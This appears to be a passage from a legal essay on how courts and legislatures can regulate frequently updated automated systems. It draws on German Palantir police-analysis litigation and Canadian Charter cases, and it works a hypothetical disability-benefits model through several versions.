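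The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, is less impressed by these principles. Its submission to the Constitutional Court, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), cites reporting by German broadcasters that the platform still processes as much data as before and that Hesse only hid some of the results from officers. The same journalists counted about 15,000 uses a year, so the judgment does not seem to have reduced police use of the platform much.

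If the reporting is right, the court will have to decide whether hiding results is enough. Each side can find support in the 2023 judgment. The court counted limits on access among the ways to make analysis less intrusive, but it also found that the software interferes with the rights of everyone whose data it processes, whether or not an officer sees the data.

The club's most important argument concerns updates. The law lets the head of the agency order substantial changes to the system after hearing from the state's data protection commissioner. Kurz and colleagues point out that an update can add data sources, alter how the software weighs connections or introduce a new kind of analysis. Somebody, they add, has to decide which updates count as substantial. Two very different systems could both comply with the statute. The law requires reliable methods and forbids discriminatory algorithms,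 but the club objects that it sets no binding procedure for testing updates against those standards.

Bavaria's experience suggests that one inspection is not enough. In 2023, it had the Fraunhofer Institute, a research organisation, examine its version of the Palantir software. The review cost €430,000, but it covered the software at only one point in time and did not estimate how often the software produced false matches. The club thinks Bavaria's current version very probably differs from the one the institute saw. It wants the police at least to record which version was running, and with what settings, at any given time.

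The club opposes the platform and is supporting the complaint against Bavaria's law, so a court should not treat its account of the software as neutral. But its point about updates follows largely from the text of the statute, and Hesse could answer it by publishing test results for each major version.

### AI enters the law while the case is pending

Hesse changed the 2023 law again before the court could review it. The 2023 version had required the software to follow a rule-based sequence of steps defined by humans. In December 2024 the legislature deleted this requirement so that police could use AI, and the change took effect in February 2025.

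The official reasons appear in Brock Müller Ziegenbein's *Normenkontrollantrag* (2025), a law firm's application to Hesse's constitutional court on behalf of the Green group in the state parliament. According to these reasons, AI would simplify complex analysis and help police combine different data formats, identify criminal networks and find leads in unstructured data more quickly. The governing parties had promised this in their coalition agreement, and said police would use AI within the limits of the European Union's AI Act.

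These are sensible reasons for wanting the technology. But the lawyers at Brock Müller Ziegenbein say the official reasons do not mention what the Constitutional Court said about AI, even though the court was ruling on an earlier version of the same section. The court required special safeguards for self-learning systems and barred police from using such systems before there is an identifiable danger. The lawyers argue that deleting a prohibition does not create those safeguards, and that the AI Act adds to constitutional requirements instead of replacing them.

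The procedure was also poor. The governing parties introduced the change on 5 December, after the public hearing on the bill, and refused the opposition's request for another. Parliament passed the law a week later. Courts would have had much more reason to defer to the legislature on the evidence if it had heard from experts on AI.

The episode counts against the dialogue proposal's fifth premise, that each round leaves the rule better informed. Hesse's first reply incorporated much of the judgment, but its second removed a limit without replacing it. The complainants might object that little was lost, since they had already argued in June 2024 that the 2023 wording did not exclude AI.

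The limit at least forced parliament to consider whether police could use a self-learning system. Under the 2018 law, police could have added one without a change to the statute.

The second complaint was still pending in September 2026, more than three years after the 2023 law took effect. By then Hesse was reconsidering the software. According to n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026), the state's Palantir licence is due to expire in 2027, so the police may be using a different product when the court rules. The judgment would still matter, because the statute is not tied to a particular product.

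### Other states and the federal government

The Constitutional Court told legislators to improve the law rather than rejecting the new tool altogether, and the ruling had effects well beyond the two states that lost. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of federal and state legislation. He also places the judgment in a series of nearly three dozen in which the Court has reviewed the information powers of security agencies. German legislatures lost again despite a great deal of practice at this kind of exchange.

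Bavaria's platform, VeRA, also uses Gotham. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* states that the police there used it for at least a year without a legal basis. The state then passed a law, and GFF lodged a complaint against it in July 2025. The complaint, *Verfassungsbeschwerde Art. 61a BayPAG* (2025), deals at length with the law's clarity, including its references to provisions that other legislatures control. Because of these references, Bavaria's rule could change without a vote in Bavaria. This case, too, is pending.

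GFF challenged North Rhine-Westphalia's police law in October 2022. The state amended the law extensively in late 2025, before the court had ruled, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear the complaint. The litigation may have helped to produce a better law. The police can still use Gotham under the new rules. The court's refusal is not a ruling that those rules are constitutional, and anyone who wants such a ruling will probably have to bring a new challenge.

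In 2026 the federal justice and interior ministries drafted bills on digital investigation. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, explains that the bills would also let the federal criminal police and the Federal Police use automated data analysis. In her view, the drafts do not stop officers from searching far more data than they need, and they leave questions about discrimination and human control unanswered.

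Other scholars criticise the new laws on related grounds. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the options the court gave them, especially limits on the data. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that permanently pooling police data is a serious interference even before anyone runs a search. Botta also argues that the laws are unconstitutional because they set no time limits for keeping the data and no threshold for storing them. Hesse's law does set a usual limit of two years, but only for telephone traffic data.

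Dirk Peglow, who heads a German detectives' association, has urged interior ministers to pass rules for such platforms that comply with the constitution as quickly as possible. Without them, he says, investigators have to pursue criminal and terrorist networks as they did twenty years ago, while crime moves online. His argument supports having a law but doesn't show that the law must be broad. The 2023 judgment would allow even far-reaching analysis if lives were in identifiable danger.

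The court has not ruled on any of the new laws, so nobody yet knows whether they are good enough. Complainants and academic critics have written most of the public commentary. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, considers many of the constitutional limits still open. She adds that these tools usually count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so the states must also satisfy European rules.

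### What would work under the Charter

A Canadian court could review what a statute permits without adopting any German doctrine. In the 1980s, courts struck down the tax search power because of what the statute allowed, and in the Clearview case Feasby considered how Alberta's law would affect search engines that were not before him. A court could find that a law allowing police to analyse any record by any method authorises unreasonable searches under section 8. But the claimant would first have to show that combining records the police already hold is a new search. This step is easier in Germany because the German right covers each further use of personal data.

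The choice between narrow powers and strict conditions would also fit section 8 and the last two steps of the Oakes test. A Canadian judge who struck down a broad power could explain, as the German judges did, which limits would justify a lower threshold. The legislature would then have several ways to reply.

Interim conditions would be a larger step, but they have precedent. A German statute lets judges keep an unconstitutional law in force, and case law lets them narrow it in the meantime. Canadian courts have no such statute, but when the Supreme Court extended the deadline in *Carter*, it let people ask a judge for permission to receive help in dying. A court that can attach that condition to a delay could presumably require police to give written reasons for each search.

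Other features depend more on German law. The complainants in Hesse had to show only some probability that the analysis affected them, since people rarely learn of secret measures. The Green group could go to the state's court without any affected person. German courts also insist that the legislature decide the essential questions itself, whereas the Supreme Court of Canada has accepted a public body's binding and accessible policy as a legal basis for limiting rights. A Canadian court might therefore accept a regulation like Hesse's on the point that Singelnstein attacks.

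Hesse also could not lawfully keep its old precautionary power after September 2023. A Canadian province in the same position could use the notwithstanding clause to override section 8 of the Charter and keep its law unchanged.

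## Writing rules and judgments for systems that keep changing

When a Canadian court suspends a ruling, it often gives the legislature twelve months to write a replacement law. Some AI developers release new models faster than that. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its announcements *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. If a court had ruled against a system built on Claude Fable 5 on the day the model was released, and suspended the ruling for a year, the legislature would still have had seven months left when Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

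A suspension adds to the time already spent waiting for the judgment. The Supreme Court of Canada decided *Bedford* (2013), on the prostitution laws, six months after the hearing, then suspended the judgment for a year. A developer that released a model every five months would have released three in those eighteen months.

This comparison exaggerates the problem for most public bodies, which do not have to install every new release. Many government scoring tools, like the risk scores that Jeffrey Ewert challenged, hardly change, so a legislature could take five years to reply to a ruling and still describe the tools correctly. The problem with these tools is instead that nobody makes the agency find out how well they work.

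The ordinary exchange between courts and legislatures therefore needs two improvements. Replies have to keep fitting the software as it changes, and officials have to learn something from each round. Legislatures could do part of this work when they draft statutes, and judges could do part when they write orders.

### Rules about what a system does

Technology-neutral drafting limits what an agency may use a system for and what the system may do to people, but leaves the technique open. For example, a legislature could forbid an agency to refuse benefits using any software that it has not tested for unequal errors. That rule would still apply if the vendor changed techniques, whereas a ban on refusing benefits using a neural network would no longer apply once the vendor switched to something else.

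*The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Knight Institute essay by the American legal scholars Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq, gives good reasons for drafting this way. Machine learning ranges from methods close to college-level regression analysis to systems that learn by trial and error, and people stop thinking of a tool as AI once it becomes common. The essay proposes regulating the "AI system", meaning a learning tool together with the institution that uses it and the policy it carries out. A benefits model, for example, has to balance the risk of refusing people who qualify against the risk of paying people who don't. That balance is a policy choice, and a statute can set it without mentioning the code.

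A rule about effects is also harder to avoid by having a person sign off on the system's output. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the European Union's Court of Justice indicated that a credit score can count as an automated decision if it decisively influences the person who makes the final decision. Pollicino (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law*, concludes that courts should look at what a system does and give little weight to its label. A Canadian statute that covered only "fully automated" decisions would not apply to those made by a caseworker who accepts nearly every recommendation.

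The main weakness of neutral wording is that it can permit too much. A statute that lets police use "any suitable analytical tool" will never go out of date, but a court that reviews what a statute permits, as Germany's Constitutional Court did, would probably strike it down. An agency given a duty to be "fair" cannot tell from it what to do. Regulators also have to measure effects, which takes more work than checking whether a product contains a forbidden technique.

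Naming a technique in a statute can still be useful when legislators want to decide for themselves whether to allow it. Hesse's requirement for rule-based software, for example, meant that the state parliament had to vote before police could use AI. A sensible statute would probably combine technology-neutral duties with a few named prohibitions.

### What a legislature can leave to a regulator

A legislature can also set limits by statute and delegate the detailed rules to a regulator. For example, the statute might require that a model wrongly refuse at most 20 more people per 1,000 in one group than among everyone else. The regulator would decide how many files to test, who checks the correct answers and how often to repeat the test. It could revise these rules in weeks.

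The weakness of delegation is that regulators may not do what legislators wanted. In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, Cuéllar and Huq (2022) explain that a regulator may have different policy preferences, become too close to the industry or slack off. Courts can correct some of this, but regulated companies can use litigation to delay good rules, and an agency with a small budget may avoid acting because it fears being sued.

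The same essay considers a more radical solution, in which the law itself contains a learning algorithm. A pollution standard, for instance, could adjust automatically as factories changed their behaviour. Legislators would have to define their goal precisely, because such an algorithm has to be given a weight for each kind of error. They would also rely less on the regulator's later discretion. But engineers would make important design choices that the public might never notice, and the algorithm could keep applying the goals of a majority that had long since lost office.

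A self-adjusting rule that limits Charter rights might fail section 1's requirement of an intelligible standard, because people cannot rely on a threshold that moves without notice. Publishing each change with reasons seems safer, even if it is slower.

### Comparing what different agencies have tried

Delegation would be more useful if regulators learned from more than one agency. *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (Dorf and Sabel, 1998) proposed a system for the United States, democratic experimentalism, with this as its central idea. Local bodies choose their own methods and in return must report results in a form that others can compare. A central agency pools the results and sets a minimum standard based on the best practice found so far. This "rolling" minimum rises when somebody does better.

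Dorf and Sabel illustrate the difference with a dispute over air pollution. A federal statute imposed strict licensing on every "stationary source" of emissions. The environmental agency had counted each polluting device as a source for various purposes, but the Reagan administration wanted to count a whole plant as one, so that a company could offset a dirty device with a cleaner one. The Supreme Court found the term ambiguous and deferred to the agency. In an experimentalist system, some states could have regulated devices and others whole plants, until the results showed which approach led to the stricter standard.

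Courts would then review how the agency searched for solutions, but not which one it chose. A judge would ask whether the agency had gathered and compared results from people with relevant experience. A state that wanted to keep a different method would have to show that its method worked at least as well as the standard one, or that local conditions made the standard one impractical. Sabel and Simon's *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State* similarly describes a central government that gives local units broad discretion but measures their performance so that they keep learning.

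Comparing results across governments fits the Oakes test, even though the idea is American. If a neighbouring province's system catches as much fraud while wrongly refusing half as many people, a court at the minimal impairment step has direct evidence that a less harmful method works. A court case seldom produces such evidence, because the court usually examines only one government's system.

Canada's division of powers makes the scheme harder to organise. Ottawa cannot order the provinces to run their welfare systems its way, so they would have to agree on common measures. Some provinces would also lag behind, and their residents would live under the worse rule in the meantime. Experimentation justifies different safeguards in different provinces, but it does not justify letting any province fall below what the Charter requires.

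### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

An expiry date ends a statute, or one power in it, on a fixed day unless the legislature votes to keep it. A compulsory review is milder. A committee must examine the law by a certain date, but the law stays in force whatever the committee finds. Legislatures tend to leave a law alone until there is a crisis or a court ruling, and both measures address this.

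The power to use an automated system could expire after five years, as an override does, but the safeguards should not expire with it. If the duty to test a benefits model lapsed while the agency kept using the model, applicants would lose that protection because the legislature had not voted to renew it.

Legislators can renew a power without learning anything, or postpone the date, as Parliament twice did with assisted dying. A date chosen years ahead is also unrelated to when the software changes. Five years is too long for a model that the vendor replaces twice a year, while a new debate may be a waste of time for a fixed score. It would help to add a review triggered by events, such as connecting a new kind of data or using the system for a new purpose.

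### Keeping track of versions

A log connects each decision to the version of the system that produced it. For every applicant, it would record the version and its settings, the data it used, what it recommended and what the caseworker did. An investigator could then find everyone a particular version had refused and run their files through another version to see who would have got a different answer. Pollicino calls for much the same records, including where the data came from.

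Pollicino adds that responsibility should follow control and benefit, so that someone remains answerable whatever contract an agency signs with a vendor. The law might even presume that whoever designs or operates a system is responsible unless they can show otherwise. Such a presumption would have helped Ewert with his Charter claims.

A log records what a system did, but it doesn't show whether the system was right. To check that, the agency must have qualified people decide a sample of cases without seeing the model's answers, then compare the results. It should do this before a new version goes into use and at regular intervals afterwards, because the mix of applicants can change even if the software does not.

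The agency would report any material change to the regulator. "Material" is hard to define, and a vendor's version numbers are a poor guide. A better rule would list changes that always count, such as new data, new uses, a different threshold or a retrained model, and would also require a report whenever tests show that error rates have moved by more than a set amount. The contract must also bar the vendor from updating the software without telling the agency, because the agency can't report changes it doesn't know about.

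These duties can turn into what Pollicino calls "performative compliance", in which an organisation completes a checklist while the people affected still cannot get reasons or a remedy. An agency could file hundreds of reports that nobody at the regulator has time to read. Logs also contain health and income records, so they need strict limits on access and a date for deletion.

### A judge who asks for progress reports

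Courts can help produce information after a ruling as well as before it. The leading Canadian example is the Supreme Court of Canada's 2003 decision in *Doucet-Boudreau v. Nova Scotia (Minister of Education)*. Section 23 of the Charter gives French-speaking parents in Nova Scotia the right to publicly funded French-language schools where there are enough children. The province accepted that parents in five districts were entitled to secondary schools and announced it would build them, but construction never started, and in 1998 the parents went to court.

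Justice Arthur LeBlanc ordered the province and its French-language school board to use their "best efforts" to provide schools and programmes by deadlines that ran from September 2000 to September 2001. He also required them to report their progress to him at hearings, which began in July 2000. Before each hearing, an education official had to file a sworn statement, and the parents' side could question the officials who made these statements and present its own evidence. The province had built the schools by the time the case reached the Supreme Court.

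The province appealed only the reporting hearings. Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal agreed that a judge has no further authority over a case after deciding it. One judge dissented, observing that LeBlanc's order "got the job done, virtually on time". The Supreme Court restored the order by five votes to four. Justices Frank Iacobucci and Louise Arbour, writing for the majority, relied on section 24(1) of the Charter, which lets a court grant any remedy it considers "appropriate and just". They stressed that the order left the detailed choices to the government and gave LeBlanc no power to change his decision.

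The dissenters objected that the order never explained what the hearings were for or what the reports should contain. They also thought that judges should presume governments will obey, and that a deadline backed by a possible finding of contempt would have worked just as well. The majority conceded that LeBlanc should have given more guidance. An article on the case, *Doucet-Boudreau, dialogue and judicial activism*, describes the reaction to the Supreme Court's decision as a "tempest".

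A judge who ruled against an automated system could avoid a vague order by listing what each report must contain, such as the version in use, every change since the last hearing and the latest error rates. Such a list would have helped in *Ewert*, where the Court declared that the prison service had to do research but did not ask to see it. However, Ewert won under the prisons statute, and section 24(1) of the Charter provides remedies only for breaches of the Charter.

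A software case also lacks the natural end point of a building project. LeBlanc could stop supervising once the schools opened, but an agency might update its model for decades. The majority expressly said that the appeal did not concern broader, continuing judicial involvement in running public institutions, so the precedent gives little support for permanent supervision. A judge could more safely ask for reports until a new statute takes effect and leave later versions of the model to a regulator.

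### When new evidence reopens a settled question

Lower courts must normally follow the rulings of higher ones. According to *Beer, Bedford, and beyond*, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's review of the recent cases, a trial judge may reconsider a settled point if somebody raises a new legal issue or if a change in circumstances or evidence "fundamentally shifts the parameters of the debate".

The assisted dying litigation shows how much the facts behind a ruling can change. In 1993 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on assisted suicide, and one judge noted that no other Western democracy expressly allowed assisted dying. By 2010 eight jurisdictions permitted some form of it, among them the Netherlands, Belgium and Oregon. The judges in 1993 could not have had the evidence that, according to the Court in *Carter v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2015), these places had produced on how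 the practice worked and how well safeguards protected vulnerable people.

A New Brunswick judge departed from a 1921 ruling on trade between provinces after a historian testified that the ruling misread the intentions of the constitution's drafters. In *R. v. Comeau* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a new interpretation of old events was not enough to justify departing from precedent. For software, this suggests that a new expert opinion about old test results would probably not justify departing from an earlier ruling, while measurements showing that a new model behaves very differently would have a better chance.

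A claimant would often not need the exception. If a court has upheld a statute on condition that the agency's model makes few errors, someone harmed by a less accurate version can argue that the condition is no longer met, without questioning the earlier ruling. The exception matters when a higher court has upheld the statute itself. It lets the law respond to new evidence, but someone must first gather that evidence and pay for a trial. The exception does not require anyone to look for evidence, so its value depends heavily on logs and published tests.

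### One benefits model under both arrangements

This example compares the ordinary Charter exchange with one that includes these additions. Each year, 10,000 eligible people, half of them women, apply to a province for disability benefits. A model recommends whom to accept, and caseworkers nearly always agree. Version 1 of the model wrongly refuses 80 of every 1,000 eligible applicants with psychiatric conditions, compared with 40 of every 1,000 other eligible applicants.

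On 1 March 2027, because of this difference, a court strikes down the provision that authorises the model, but suspends its ruling for a year. On 1 September the vendor supplies version 2, which reads longer medical notes and brings the rate for psychiatric conditions down to 45. The legislature passes a new law on 1 February 2028. Version 3, due on 1 January 2029, uses employment records and treats a gap in paid work as a sign that someone can manage without help. Because many women have taken time off to raise children, it wrongly refuses 90 of every 1,000 eligible women, compared with 30 of every 1,000 eligible men.

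Under the ordinary exchange, legislators work from the judgment, which describes version 1. They require a doctor to check every refusal that involves a psychiatric condition. This responds carefully to the court's reasons, but version 2 has already removed most of the problem. The doctor's check then does nothing for most of the women version 3 refuses. Some win individual appeals, but nobody compares the cases.

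Suppose a legal clinic notices the pattern after a year and sues on 1 January 2030. If the case takes 41 months, as Clearview's challenge in Alberta did, the court rules on 1 June 2033. By then, the model has wrongly refused about 1,325 more women than it would have at the men's rate.

With the additions, the judge orders the ministry in March 2027 to report any change to the model during the suspension and include test results. In September the ministry reports on 600 eligible applicants from each group. Version 2 has wrongly refused 27 of those with psychiatric conditions and 24 of the others, whereas version 1 would have wrongly refused about 48 and 24. Legislators now know that an update can change who is at risk, so they write a general rule. The ministry must test every material change for differences in wrongful refusals by sex, age and type of disability, and may not use a version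 if the rates differ by more than 20 per 1,000. A regulator sets the testing method, and the power to use the model expires after five years.

The regulator therefore sees the results for version 3 before the ministry uses that version to refuse anyone. The ministry keeps using version 2 while the vendor removes the employment gaps.

| Date | Ordinary exchange | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
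| March 2027 | The court and legislature learn about version 1 | The same, and the judge orders reports on changes |
| September 2027 | Only the ministry and vendor know about version 2, and nobody measures the gap | The judge, claimants and legislators learn that the gap has shrunk |
| February 2028 | Legislators vote on evidence about version 1 | Legislators vote on evidence about version 2 |
| January 2029 | Nobody knows that version 3 refuses more women | The regulator knows and has stopped version 3 |
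| 2033 | The court learns about the gap after more than four years | Legislators deciding on renewal have five years of test results |

How much the additions can reveal depends on sample size. By the usual statistical standards, the ministry would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as version 3's with about 240 eligible women and 240 eligible men. For the same chance of detecting version 2's remaining gap of 5 per 1,000, it would need about 25,500 people in each group, more than apply in a year. The ministry could therefore truthfully report that the gap had shrunk, but not that it had disappeared.

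The example also makes the regulator's task easier by assuming that it happens to test for the characteristic that matters, the ministry reports honestly, and enough doctors are available to recheck the files. If version 3 had misread answers given through interpreters, tests by sex, age and disability might have missed the problem. Testing also delays the benefits of a better version. If version 3 had halved the errors for everybody, applicants would have been left with a worse model during each month of checking.

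### Harms that never reach a court

Courts see only the harms that somebody litigates, which is the most obvious objection to relying on the exchange. A person has to know that software affected the decision, suspect that it was wrong, and find the money to sue. Clearview could afford to challenge three provincial orders, but most people refused a benefit cannot afford to sue. Costs awards help a little. The Supreme Court of Canada awarded the Nova Scotia parents their full legal costs, including the cost of the reporting hearings, but the parents had to bring the case first.

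An update can even end a case before the court decides it. Judges normally refuse to hear a moot dispute, one in which a ruling would no longer affect the parties. An agency that replaced a faulty model shortly before the hearing could argue that nothing was left to decide. In *Doucet-Boudreau*, the Supreme Court of Canada heard the appeal after the province had built the schools, partly because governments might comply with reporting orders before anyone could appeal. A court could hear a moot software case for a similar reason, but it does not have to.

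Some serious harms also raise no obvious question of rights. If a model wrongly refused 100 of every 1,000 eligible applicants in every group, it would do more damage than version 3, but an equality claim would fail because the groups were treated equally. Cuéllar and Huq argue in the Knight Institute essay that regulators should focus more on what policy a system carries out than on whether it violates a right. That view goes too far if it makes rights secondary, but it covers a large area that Charter cases can miss. A regulator can find such errors by auditing a random sample of decisions, without waiting for a claimant.

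### Whether elected politicians still decide

Delegation also moves part of the reply away from the elected legislature, and Hogg and Bushell relied on the legislature's final say to answer the democratic objection. This matters most when a technical instruction contains a political choice. A regulator that raised the permitted gap from 20 to 40 per 1,000 would be deciding how much inequality is acceptable. Deciding how many files to sample is mostly a matter of statistics, to which legislators have little to contribute.

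The statute could reflect this difference by letting the regulator tighten the permitted gap on its own but requiring a vote to loosen it. The regulator would still have real power, because a weak testing method can make a gap look smaller than it is. The regulator should therefore have to publish its methods and let outsiders challenge them.

Dorf and Sabel would answer that experimentalism adds a different kind of democracy, in which citizens take part in the local decisions that affect them. This argument is more convincing for neighbourhood policing than for disability benefits, because people who are ill and short of money have little time for consultations. Their participation would improve the regulator's work but could not replace a vote on the limits.

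### Harms that cannot wait for a ruling

Some harms are too severe or permanent to leave until a court rules. A man wrongly arrested by police can be compensated, but he cannot get back the time he spent in custody. People cannot change their faces after a biometric database leaks. Delay can also destroy a right. In the Nova Scotia case, the majority noted that each year without French schools made children more likely to assimilate, until there might be too few of them left to justify building the schools.

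Pollicino argues that European regulation of AI has been a "cat-and-mouse" game in which lawmakers respond to harm after it has happened. Lawmakers should instead impose duties while developers are still designing a system and keep them in force for as long as anyone uses it. Advance approval makes most sense when mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, so a program that recommends whom to detain needs it far more than one that sorts incoming letters.

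A regulator can also act quickly once a product is in use. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned it over the collection of personal data and the lack of effective age checks, and OpenAI then strengthened its privacy safeguards. No Canadian court challenge to a statute could have led to a final ruling and a legislative reply in four months.

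Acting in advance has its own risks. A regulator may stop useful systems because it will get the blame for a visible disaster but not for benefits that never arrive. It may also approve a harmful system and then be reluctant to admit its mistake. Courts are useful because they did not take part in the approval. They can make the regulator explain its decision in public, and they can overturn the decision if it breaches the Charter.

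Courts can also set deadlines for duties that governments already accept. Reports clearly showed that assimilation in Nova Scotia was reaching critical levels, but the province did not build the promised schools until a judge set dates and called officials back to explain themselves.

They are also open to people whom the regulator overlooked. An applicant who used an interpreter and was wrongly refused by version 3 could bring a claim even if no official had thought to test for that problem. Her lawyers could use the log to find other applicants who had used interpreters and compare their results, which is the kind of evidence Ewert did not have.
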